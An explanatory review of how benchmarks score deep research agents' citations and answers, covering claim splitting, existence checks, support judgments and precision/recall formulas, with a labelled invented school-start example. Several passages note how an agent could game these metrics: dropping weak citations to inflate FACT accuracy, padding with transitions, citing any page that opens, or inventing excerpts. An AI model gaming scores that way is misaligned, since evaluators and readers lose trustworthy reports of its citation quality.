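# Citation accuracy and answer quality in deep research agents: how each is measured and why the scores diverge

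## What a cited research report contains and what can be scored in it

A deep research agent is a language model that searches and reads sources over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer one, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), and several laboratories have released open versions. People use these agents for literature reviews, market analysis and legal research, where a reader will want to know the source of each statement.

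Researchers compare such agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a procedure for scoring the reports. For example, ScholarQA-CS2 contains computer science questions, and DeepResearch Bench covers many fields. The scoring covers both citations and content, and an agent may do well on one and badly on the other.

### From question to report

Suppose a school board member asks ChatGPT whether starting school later in the morning helps teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, an intermediate model first asks follow-up questions (for example, which age group the user means and whether "helps" refers to sleep or marks). It then rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt for the research model, which may work for tens of minutes.

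*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this work to three actions: search, which returns a list of titles, web addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the text of one page; and stop. The agent writes the report r from the question q and the pool of evidence D it has gathered, so r = f(q, D).

The agent revises its plan between actions based on what it has read, unlike a system that searches once and summarizes the results. For example, if a study of sleep mentions bus timetables, the agent may then search for those. The amount of searching varies widely. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) states that a single run often takes hundreds of searches, whereas *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) capped its agent at ten calls to its search and reading tools.

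*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) lists four jobs that any deep research system has: breaking the question into simpler ones, gathering information, keeping track of it, and writing an answer that names its sources. Many systems divide these jobs among several agents. In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Liu (2026) describes planning agents that explore sources and refine a research plan, research agents that investigate and draft their own sections in parallel, and a review of the whole report that leads to revisions of single sections. Anthropic's Research feature has a separate sub-agent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

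Dividing the work among agents can introduce errors. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems with similar roles. A searcher shortens the pages that the search engine returns, a researcher turns the shortened text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compare the process to a game of telephone, since each handover can damage the content, the citations, or both. For example, a study might find that mathematics marks rose at one school after it adopted a later start time. If the searcher's summary dropped "at one school" and the notes dropped "mathematics", the report would state that later starts raise marks. The citation would still lead to the study, but the study would not support so broad a claim.

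### What the citations look like

A citation in these reports can point to a web page, a named academic paper, or a quoted excerpt from a paper.

The simplest form of citation is a web link. In OpenAI's output format, the final answer comes with a list of links, each with a web address, a page title, and start and end positions in the answer's text. The link takes the reader to a page, where they have to find the relevant passage. A citation to a named paper gives the authors, title and usually the year, so the reader can find the paper even if its web address has changed, but they still have to search the text.

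Excerpts make part of that search unnecessary. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives the full report format for ScholarQA-CS2, in which each citation should come with snippets copied from the paper, plus the paper's title if there is one. Shao and colleagues trained their agent to wrap each claim in a tag that identifies a source, ideally a snippet rather than a whole page. They observe that commercial systems typically provide only links to pages and that open models often omit citations. Anthropic offers developers a similar feature for documents they supply. It splits each document into sentences, and a citation can point to one sentence or several consecutive ones.

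The size of the cited unit is a design choice. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, compares three sizes. A citation to a whole document, such as an employee handbook, shows little more than which document the answer came from. A citation to a block, such as one paragraph of a contract, is more precise. A citation to a line range shows the exact supporting text but is harder for models to produce. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems and line ranges where the user has to verify the precise passage.

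*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an AI system for the main complaints about a company's products and receives a polished paragraph naming three attributes that drive the bad reviews. When checking the paragraph, the analyst cannot tell which documents the system retrieved, whether its filter silently dropped some of them, or whether one of the three attributes has no source. The analyst may have to redo part of the analysis by hand.

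Academic papers make this worse. A claim may rest on one line of a table in a thirty-page article, and the abstract may put the finding more broadly than the results do. Someone with twenty claims to check and twenty whole papers to read will probably check two or three. With twenty excerpts the same person can look at all of them, and open the paper where the excerpt seems too short. (Excerpts bring a risk of their own: Hirsch and colleagues count it as an error when the cut removes context that the passage needs.)

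### Claims, support and judges

A **claim** is a single checkable statement taken from a report. One sentence may contain several claims, and a heading or opening remark may contain none. An **inline citation**, placed at a claim, points to the source that should support it. An **evidence excerpt** is the passage from a source that the agent or the evaluator offers as support.

A source **supports** a claim when its text alone establishes the claim, without help from the reader's general knowledge or anything else the agent read. Support can be full, partial or absent. It differs from truth, since a blog post with a wrong date fully supports a claim with the same wrong date. It also differs from relevance, since a page can deal with the claim's topic without establishing its specific facts. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks separately whether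 each citation's link opens, whether the page deals with the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the specific facts.

Grounding is a broader term. A report is grounded if its content comes from the evidence the agent gathered and is faithful to it. A sentence can therefore be well grounded but badly cited. Hirsch and colleagues call a sentence a hallucination if nothing in the agent's material supports it. They distinguish this from a sentence for which the agent had a source but failed to cite it, though the two may look the same to a reader.

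Evaluators often score the content of an answer with a **rubric**, a question-specific list of points that a good answer should contain or satisfy. A rubric for the school question might include the effects on sleep and marks, and the drawbacks for families. Because the reports are long and numerous, an **LLM judge**, a language model used to grade another model's output, does much of the grading. In the training of DR Tulu, for instance, the judge gave zero, half or full marks for each point of the rubric. An LLM judge can also check whether an evidence excerpt supports a claim.

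### Three questions about one report

A report can be scored on whether its cited sources support its sentences, by comparing each claim with the text it cites. Suppose a patient asks whether grapefruit juice interferes with a certain medicine. The agent reads the official leaflet and gives a correct and complete answer, but it links to the manufacturer's home page, which doesn't mention grapefruit. The patient can't confirm the answer from that citation.

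A report can be scored on whether the agent found and used the evidence that matters. This requires comparing the report with the evidence available outside it, so reading the citations is not enough. Suppose a traveller asks whether a trip calls for a particular vaccination. The report correctly recommends it and cites three travel blogs that do the same, but the agent never opened the health authority's page, where the advice originates. The answer is correct and each sentence has a supporting source, but the evidence is secondhand, and another report that relies on such blogs may repeat a blogger's mistake.

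A report can be scored on whether it answers the question. For example, a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep a deposit because of a worn carpet. The agent finds the right statute and cites it accurately, and the report explains the statute's history, main clauses and complaints procedure, but it doesn't say whether ordinary wear counts as damage. Checking the citations and the search would not reveal this omission.

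Benchmark designers make similar, though not always identical, distinctions. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, score verifiability, retrieval quality and knowledge synthesis, which correspond closely to the three questions in that order. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, measures in one audit whether a report attributes its claims to the wrong sources and whether it omits necessary facts. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* treats consistency across sources as a separate aim alongside grounding and completeness, and requires a good report to meet all three.

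Real failures also overlap more than the examples of the patient, the traveller and the tenant suggest. An agent that misses the most important study will usually write a worse answer too. The three questions may therefore not measure three different abilities, even though they can have different answers for the same report.

### A passage to score

The following passage, its figures and the papers it names are invented. It answers the school board member's question of whether starting school later in the morning helps teenagers. Each surname in brackets stands for a paper.

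> Students slept about half an hour longer on school nights after one high school moved its first lesson from 8:00 to 9:00 (Adams). Schools that made such a change also had fewer late arrivals (Bell; Brook). Later start times raise teenagers' exam marks (Cole). About one school district in six had adopted a later start by 2022. Later starts also reduce car crashes among teenage drivers (Ellis).

The example passage makes five claims, one per sentence, and has five citations. Four of the cited papers exist, and a reader who looked them up would find the following.

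| Claim | Citation | What the reader finds | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: students slept longer | Adams | A study of the school in question, with a rise of 31 minutes on school nights after the move from 8:00 to 9:00 | Full |
| B: fewer late arrivals | Bell | Attendance records from twelve schools before and after a later start; late arrivals fell | Full |
| B: fewer late arrivals | Brook | A survey of the start times that parents prefer, without attendance data | Absent; same topic only |
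| C: exam marks rise | Cole | Higher mathematics marks at one school after a later start; no other subject or school | Partial |
| D: one district in six | None | Nothing to look up | No citation, though the claim needs one |
| E: fewer car crashes | Ellis | No such paper | Absent |

Claim A is the easy case because a single sentence from Adams could serve as its evidence excerpt: "After the first lesson moved from 8:00 to 9:00, students slept 31 minutes longer on school nights."

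Bell is enough to support claim B. The Brook citation adds no support and takes up some of the reader's time. Whether an evaluator should mark the agent down for including it depends on whether the evaluator is counting claims or citations.

Graders are most likely to disagree about claim C. Cole's paper is real, is on the right subject, and reports higher marks, so a lenient grader accepts the citation. But the paper supports only a narrower statement, that mathematics marks rose at one school, so a strict grader marks the citation as a failure. A school board might act differently on the narrower statement than on claim C.

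Claim D needs a citation because it is a specific figure that no reader could be expected to know. The agent may have read it in a good source or made it up, and a reader can't tell which from the passage.

Claim E looks better than claim D but is arguably worse, because the name Ellis can lead readers to trust the claim and search for a paper that nobody wrote. An evaluator has no text to compare with the claim, and so has to check whether a cited paper exists before asking whether it supports anything. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks of report quality and citation support do not verify that the cited web addresses exist.

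## Extracting the claims and confirming that the cited sources exist

To score a report's citations, an evaluator first lists the report's claims and the citations that belong to each. The evaluator then checks whether every cited source exists. Both steps come before judging whether the sources support the claims, and mistakes in either step affect the later scores.

### Splitting a report into claims

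An LLM judge usually does the splitting, following written rules. *PaperTrail* (2026), for example, requires each claim to keep its original meaning and make sense on its own. To meet the second requirement, the judge often has to reword the text. "Schools that made such a change also had fewer late arrivals", from the school passage, is unclear by itself, so the judge would rewrite it as "Schools that moved their first lesson later had fewer late arrivals".

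Benchmark designers differ on how small a claim should be. *ReportBench* (2025) counts each sentence as one claim, which is simple, but a sentence can make several assertions. Suppose a report states that later starts lengthen sleep and reduce absence, and the cited study covers only sleep. A report made up of such sentences would score 0% if each sentence counted as one claim, because the cited study doesn't support the whole sentence, and 50% if each counted as two.

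Splitting a sentence into clauses matters most when it has several citations. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, pairs each citation with the part of the sentence it supports. If a sentence cites one source for the accuracy of one method and a second source for the speed of another, the tool checks the first source only for the accuracy. If it checked each source against the whole sentence, both would fail because neither covers all of it. When two citations support the same statement, as Bell and Brook do in the school passage, they share one claim.

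Splitting can also go too far. The extraction prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) calls for claims that a reader could assess independently, not a separate claim for every number. "From 8:00 to 9:00" in claim A would therefore not be split.

Some evaluators work through a report section by section. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the judge for ScholarQA-CS2 lists the claims and citations in each section. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the judge extracts claims from one highlighted section and uses the rest of the report only as context. The extracted claims are still small, even though the judge handles a whole section at once.

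Even with the same instructions, judges differ in how finely they split a text into claims. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of expert reports, compared two models with human annotators, who found 7.22 claims per paragraph. GPT-5.2 found 7.91 when given ten sentences at a time. The cheaper GPT-5-mini, which the benchmark uses with twenty sentences at a time, found only 5.19, but these covered 91% of the annotators' claims, probably because it merged claims that the annotators had kept apart. Scores from two benchmarks with different judges may therefore have different denominators.

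### Pairing claims with citations

The simplest way to match claims to sources is by position. *ResearcherBench* (2025) assigns a source to a claim if a citation marker directly follows it, and otherwise counts the claim as uncited. But writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence, and may cite a study once and then discuss it for a paragraph.

Han and colleagues therefore trace each sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on. If C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which s depends, the evaluator checks s against

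V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …, for every r in R(s).

In one example, a report cites a source for the high efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next sentence attributes that efficiency to layers of different materials but has no citation, so it inherits the source from the sentence before. The second claim passes only if the inherited source supports it.

The two rules suit different purposes. A citation right beside a sentence helps a reader check that sentence. An evaluator checking whether the report is based on evidence at all would miss much of that evidence by looking only at adjacent citations.

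### Deciding which statements need a citation

Most evaluators exempt some statements. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) exempts common sense and transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question". ReportBench also leaves out opinions and vague statements. *CiteEval* (2025) extends the exemption to statements that repeat what the user supplied or follow from the answer's own reasoning, and notes that earlier methods had implicitly penalized or rewarded such statements.

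How an evaluator treats transitions can change the score a lot. Consider a report with twelve factual claims, six of them with a supporting citation, and eight transitions. Leaving out the transitions gives 6/12, or 50%. Counting them as failures gives 6/20, or 30%. Counting them as successes gives 14/20, or 70%, and would let an agent raise its score by adding more transitions.

Specific facts without a citation are the hard cases. Hirsch and colleagues put them in a separate class, "unknown source", and use the classification prompt to tell the judge not to assume that a nearby citation covers them. Han and colleagues use the same class but don't check these claims against sources, since none are cited. They separately measure whether claims that need evidence come with any.

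Sorting statements this way is difficult for a model. In the setting that Han and colleagues adopted, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 79 out of 100 for separating claims that need checking from the rest, and 68 for assigning all six of their classes. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The evaluator will therefore miss some claims that it should check, and check some remarks that need no source.

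### How long the cited passage should be

The length of the source passage that a citation points to can be chosen separately from the size of the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied this length in tests of four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and a complete source document divided into numbered chunks, and the model wrote an answer that cited chunks by number. The chunks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences long, and the text stayed the same across chunk sizes.

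For each statement, an LLM judge scored the share of cited chunks that were relevant and whether the cited chunks together supported the statement. The researchers combined the two into a citation score from 0 to 1. Since longer chunks mean more cited text, they compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences.

Single sentences scored poorly. In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best-scoring chunks were longer than the shortest available, and in 12 they were four or eight sentences, about a paragraph. For Llama-3.3-70B, on statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, the score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with chunks of eight. Answer correctness changed little, by −2.3% to +4.4% between each model's shortest and best chunk lengths.

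Chunk length also changed which model looked best. These are the scores of three of the models on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences:

| Model | Two-sentence chunks | Four-sentence chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.398 | 0.677 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.393 | 0.694 |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. A chunk counts as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant, so longer chunks are more likely to count. But the judge scores support on the combined text, which removes this advantage, and support also peaked at intermediate lengths in the two largest models. So the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

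The result fits OpenAI's advice to cite blocks in most systems. But the result may not fully apply to deep research agents, because Wang and colleagues always supplied the document containing the answer, and an agent has to find it. They also didn't measure how quickly people can check citations of different lengths.

### Checking that a source exists

Once each claim is matched to its citations, the evaluator looks up the sources. Checking that a source exists catches only some of the four possible faults.

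| Fault | Example | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Ellis, cited for the claim about car crashes | No record of such a paper |
| Dead link | A page that a school district has taken down | The page doesn't open, but an archive has an old copy |
| Garbled record | Adams's real study with the wrong year | The title matches, but the year doesn't |
| Real but wrong paper | Brook's survey, cited for late arrivals | Everything matches |

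To check that a cited web page exists, a program requests its address and reads the server's reply. An error suggests that the page is missing, although many publishers' sites refuse automated requests for pages that people can open. The program then searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, that suggests the address was invented, but the archive doesn't include every real page.

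For a cited paper, the program searches scholarly databases for the title, then compares the authors, year and identifier, such as a DOI. All of these should match the same work, because a citation that pairs a real title with another article's DOI would pass if the program checked only the title or only the DOI.

It isn't always clear whether a reference is a garbled record of a real paper or an invention. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Ansari classed 66% as total fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong fields. If the title is slightly off and two authors are wrong, an evaluator may have to guess which paper the writer meant, if any.

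Automatic checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems. PDF reading errors and gaps in the databases caused some of the mistakes.

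False alarms matter more when bad references are rare. If 10 references in 1,000 were bad and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 sound ones. Someone would then have to check the flagged references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated.

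### Broken web addresses in AI answers

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch applied the web page check to about 23,000 web addresses. The addresses came from ten commercial systems' existing answers to the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. Two of the systems were deep research agents, and the other eight were language models with a simpler search function. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine had no copy.

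| System | Addresses | Didn't open | Hallucinated | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight search models together | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Together, the two agents had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, more than double that of the search models, but Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the study doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more addresses. Gemini's agent was among the best on the benchmark's measure of report quality, even though about one in eight of its addresses had probably never existed.

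The researchers suggest that an agent may make up a plausible address by combining patterns from ones it has seen, and that OpenAI's agent might cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check this. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may have quite different rates.

To compare fields, the researchers gave 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three search models but no deep research agents. The share of cited links that didn't open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. It was 10.8% in healthcare and medicine, where the models differed widely, with 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include dead links to pages that once existed, so a field's share may be high because its websites change often.

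The researchers then gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests an address and searches the archive for it, so that they could check their citations and replace the bad ones before answering. On 435 of the questions, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. For GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, 7.5% of addresses were still broken after it used the tool, because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

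The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to working sites, though many restricted access. A model could also lower its rate of broken links by citing any page that opens, and the experiment didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### The audit of 111 million references

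Invented references also appear in published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) estimated the number across science by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central.

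Searching for each title in two large databases left 4.9% of references without a match. Many of these were news articles or other non-academic sources. After a language model removed them, 2.33% remained unmatched. Extracting the titles more accurately reduced this to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

Even then, an unmatched reference could be a real paper in an obscure journal. The researchers therefore used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary errors, and counted only the excess above it. For example, if 1.0% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate the hallucination rate at 0.4%. This method estimates the overall rate but doesn't identify which references are false.

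By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. The researchers estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025 by assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. The link to language models is indirect, though hallucination rates were higher in fields with more AI-assisted writing.

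A separate audit, published in The Lancet, found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues did. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 458 cited a nonexistent work in 2025, rising to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central had about 51 references per paper, so their rate of 0.27% means roughly one hallucinated reference for every seven papers.

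Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. As Badalova and Mayr explain, the Lancet team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title couldn't be found. This check would have missed invented references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues included such references, but their estimate depends on the baseline of ordinary errors staying the same.

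Existence checks may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference could eventually pass if enough authors copied it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

### The school passage after both steps

With one claim per sentence, the school passage yields claims A to E. A stricter evaluator could split claim A in two, one for the change of timetable and one for the extra sleep. ReportBench repeats a claim for each source cited, so it would list claim B twice, once with Bell and once with Brook. Claim D would go on the list of facts without a source, because the Cole citation just before it concerns exam marks and doesn't apply to claim D.

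The evaluator then looks up the five citations. Only Ellis fails, so 80% of the citations resolve. Cole and Brook pass this check even though only Adams and Bell fully support their claims.

The same gap appears in real reports. According to the summary in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), Onweller and colleagues found that most cited links worked and most pages were on the right topic, but far fewer pages supported the claims that cited them.

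## Judging whether a source supports a claim, and computing citation precision and recall

After listing the claims and looking up the sources, an evaluator asks a judge whether each source supports its claim, then turns the verdicts into a score. Benchmarks differ in how they define support, what the judge reads and which claims they count. Under five common definitions, the school passage's score ranges from 0.40 to 0.625.

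### Full, partial or absent support

TREC is a long-running series of tests of search systems, run with the US standards institute NIST. In its 2025 track on cited answers, systems wrote up to 400 words per question and cited passages from a fixed collection. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels of support that the human assessors used. A passage fully supports a sentence if it backs all the information in the sentence, and partially supports it if it backs only some.

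In one example, the cited passage describes how Jackie Robinson and others integrated American sport. The answer sentence says that such events still resonate but that racial inequality and representation remain critical concerns. This counts as partial support, presumably because the passage covers the history better than the present.

The third label, "no support", is for a passage that is completely irrelevant and backs no part of the sentence. Brook's survey from the school passage doesn't quite fit any of the three labels, because it covers school start times but not late arrivals. An assessor would probably still choose "no support".

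The judge prompt that Wang and colleagues used in their study of chunk lengths is looser and less consistent, so two judges could follow it faithfully and disagree. It defines full support as backing for most of the information in a statement, but then restricts the label to nearly identical wording. Partial support requires backing for more than half of the statement, but in the prompt's example the source supports one of two points, which is exactly half.

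Other evaluators allow only two verdicts. Onweller and colleagues score a citation 1 if the source supports the facts or is consistent with them, and 0 if the source contradicts them, doesn't contain them or leaves the judge uncertain. Claim C, that later starts raise exam marks, must then score either 1 or 0, although Cole's paper supports a narrower version of it.

*CompareDR* has five verdicts: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. Unlike a single score of zero, these verdicts distinguish a source that doesn't address the claim from one that contradicts it. In the first case the claim may still be true, but in the second the agent has probably misread the source. The prompt instructs the judge not to treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and not to assume that results from different conditions contradict each other.

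### What the judge reads

The verdict also depends on how much of the source the judge sees. Suppose the judge must decide whether Cole's paper supports claim C and sees one of the following:

| What the judge reads | What it finds | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Later school starts and student marks" | Support, if a relevant title is enough |
| Excerpt chosen by the agent | "Marks rose after the later start." | Full support |
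| Web page with the abstract | Only mathematics marks rose | Partial support |
| Full paper | Only mathematics marks rose, and the study covered one school | Partial support, with a further limit |

Evaluators differ in how readily they accept a title as support for a claim. Under the ScholarQA-CS2 prompt, which Bragg and colleagues reproduce, the judge counts a title as supporting if it suggests that the paper is probably relevant. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, the judge also usually sees only a title, a web address or similar details, but must not assume any support that these don't clearly imply. Few titles could establish a specific figure, so a low score under this stricter rule may partly reflect how little the judge saw.

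An excerpt gives the judge text to compare with the claim, but the agent chooses the excerpt. If the agent picks the broadest sentence in Cole's paper, the judge can rate an overstated claim as fully supported. A judge that fetches the full page avoids this problem, but a publisher's page may contain only the abstract, and a long page takes more time and money to check.

*CompareDR* gives the judge passages from the body of the source and doesn't accept search snippets as evidence. It also bars the judge from relying solely on unverified PDF tables or formulas for exact arithmetic, probably because text extraction can scramble them.

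### Counting claims or counting citations

With the verdicts in hand, an evaluator can calculate two basic measures, which Upadhyay and colleagues credit to earlier work by Liu and colleagues (2023):

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that at least partly support their claim ÷ all citations

Recall is low when claims lack adequate sources, and precision is low when citations add no support. In the school passage, removing the Brook citation would improve precision without changing recall, because Bell already supports claim B.

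For recall, the judge considers all of a claim's sources together. *CiteEval* describes a common automatic method that joins the cited texts and asks a model whether the sentence follows from them. For precision, the same method checks each source separately. The difference matters when a claim combines facts from several sources. For example, a report might state that later school starts lengthen sleep and reduce absence, and cite one study for each effect. The two studies support the whole claim only when taken together.

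*InsightRAG* handles such cases with a test of necessity. A citation counts if it supports the claim by itself, or if the whole group supports the claim only when that citation is included. Both studies of sleep and absence pass. Brook fails because Bell is enough without it, and Cole fails because it supports only part of claim C. The school passage would have a precision of 2/5, compared with 3/5 when partial support counts.

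Evaluators also differ on whether to pool the verdicts or average them in groups. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* (2026) evaluates systems that analyze customer feedback, where one citation can lead to many customer records. Suppose one citation leads to a single relevant record, and another to 15 records, of which 6 are relevant. Averaging the two citations' precision gives (1.00 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70, while pooling the records gives 7/16, or about 0.44. The paper argues for pooling, so that a citation with one record doesn't count as much as one with 15.

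Averaging precision by claim, rather than pooling all the citations in a research report, prevents a single claim with ten citations from dominating the score. It also suits a reader who checks one claim at a time.

### How ScholarQA-CS2 scores citations

In ScholarQA-CS2, the judge lists the claims in the report, skipping sentences of general introduction. For each claim it separates supporting citations from non-supporting ones and decides whether the claim has full support. Bragg and colleagues then calculate recall as the average of these scores over all claims:

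- 1 if any combination of the citations fully supports the claim and includes at least one supporting excerpt
- 0.5 if the judge finds support based on a paper's title, but there is no supporting excerpt
- 0 otherwise

A factual claim without a citation lowers recall. The half credit is for missing text, so a claim scores 0 for recall if an excerpt supports only part of it.

Partial support does count for precision. A citation scores 1 if an excerpt supports the claim at least partly, 0.5 if the judge has only a supportive title, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark averages the citation scores within each claim, then averages across claims. For the school passage, if the evaluator has already rejected Ellis as nonexistent, the four cited claims score:

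| Claim | Citation scores | Claim's precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adams 1 | 1 |
| B | Bell 1, Brook 0 | 0.5 |
| C | Cole 1 | 1 |
| E | Ellis 0 | 0 |

Precision is the average, 2.5/4, or 0.625. Claim D has no citations, so it lowers recall but not precision. However, the judge is prompted to assume that consecutive sentences can share citations, so it might carry Cole over from claim C to claim D. Cole does not support claim D, so precision would then fall to 2.5/5, or 0.50.

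The rule for titles also means that an agent that never provides excerpts can score at most 0.50 on either measure, however good its sources are. Hwang and colleagues report that all eight deep research systems in the benchmark can provide excerpts, but that the two ordinary language models often returned only titles. The citation scores of those two models therefore partly reflect the format of their answers.

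ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't check that the cited papers exist or contain the excerpts attributed to them. If the judge saw the Ellis citation with a convincing title, claim E would get half credit, raising recall from 0.40 to 0.50 and precision from 0.625 to 0.75. If the agent also invented a fitting excerpt, recall would reach 0.60 and precision 0.875. To avoid rewarding invented excerpts, Bragg and colleagues discarded the excerpts of systems that had no access to real literature. This doesn't protect against an agent that can search but sometimes misquotes.

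### How FACT scores citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). An LLM judge first extracts each statement paired with the URL cited for it. If several statements with the same URL give the same fact, the judge keeps only one. A program then retrieves the text of each page, and the judge marks the statement "support" or "not support" depending on whether the page provides enough evidence for it.

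If a report for task t has N(t) different pairs, and S(t) of them receive the verdict "support", then

accuracy for task t = S(t) ÷ N(t), or 0 if there are no pairs.

Citation accuracy is the average of this figure over all tasks. The second measure, effective citations per task, is the total number of supported pairs divided by the number of tasks.

The school passage contains five pairs, if each citation is a web link. Adams and Bell support their statements, while Brook and Ellis do not. If the judge also rejects Cole, citation accuracy is 2/5, or 0.40, with two effective citations. If the judge accepts Cole's evidence as sufficient, accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60, so one borderline case changes the score by 20 percentage points.

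FACT ignores uncited statements as long as the report has at least one citation. An agent could therefore raise its accuracy from 0.40 to 1.00 by removing the Brook, Cole and Ellis citations while keeping all five claims, even though three of the claims would then have no source. Recall would stay at 0.40, and the number of effective citations wouldn't change.

Counting effective citations distinguishes a report with one supported citation from a report with a hundred, even when both have the same accuracy. But an agent can raise the count by citing several pages for one fact, because FACT merges duplicates only when they have the same URL.

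Du and colleagues tested four deep research agents in April and May 2025. Dividing effective citations by accuracy lets us estimate roughly how many pairs each report contained and how many failed. These estimates are rough because the benchmark averages accuracy over tasks.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task | Unsupported pairs per task (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
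| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |

Gemini's agent and Grok had similar citation accuracy, but a Gemini report would contain roughly 25 unsupported citations, compared with two in a Grok report. It would also contain over a hundred statements supported by a cited page, compared with eight in Grok's. Neither count alone shows which report is more useful.

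### One passage, several scores

The table collects the main scores for the school passage, with Ellis counted as unsupported throughout.

| Definition | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict recall | Claims A and B, of five claims | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Recall with half credit for partial support | A and B in full, C by half | 2.5/5 = 0.50 |
| Precision pooled over citations | Adams, Bell and Cole, of five citations | 3/5 = 0.60 |
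| Precision averaged over cited claims | A and C in full, B by half, of four claims | 2.5/4 = 0.625 |
| Accuracy with full support required | Adams and Bell, of five pairs | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The two scores are both 0.40 only by coincidence, because strict recall is a fraction of claims and accuracy is a fraction of citations. Deleting claim D would raise strict recall to 2/4 without changing accuracy, while deleting only the Brook citation would raise accuracy to 2/4 without changing recall.

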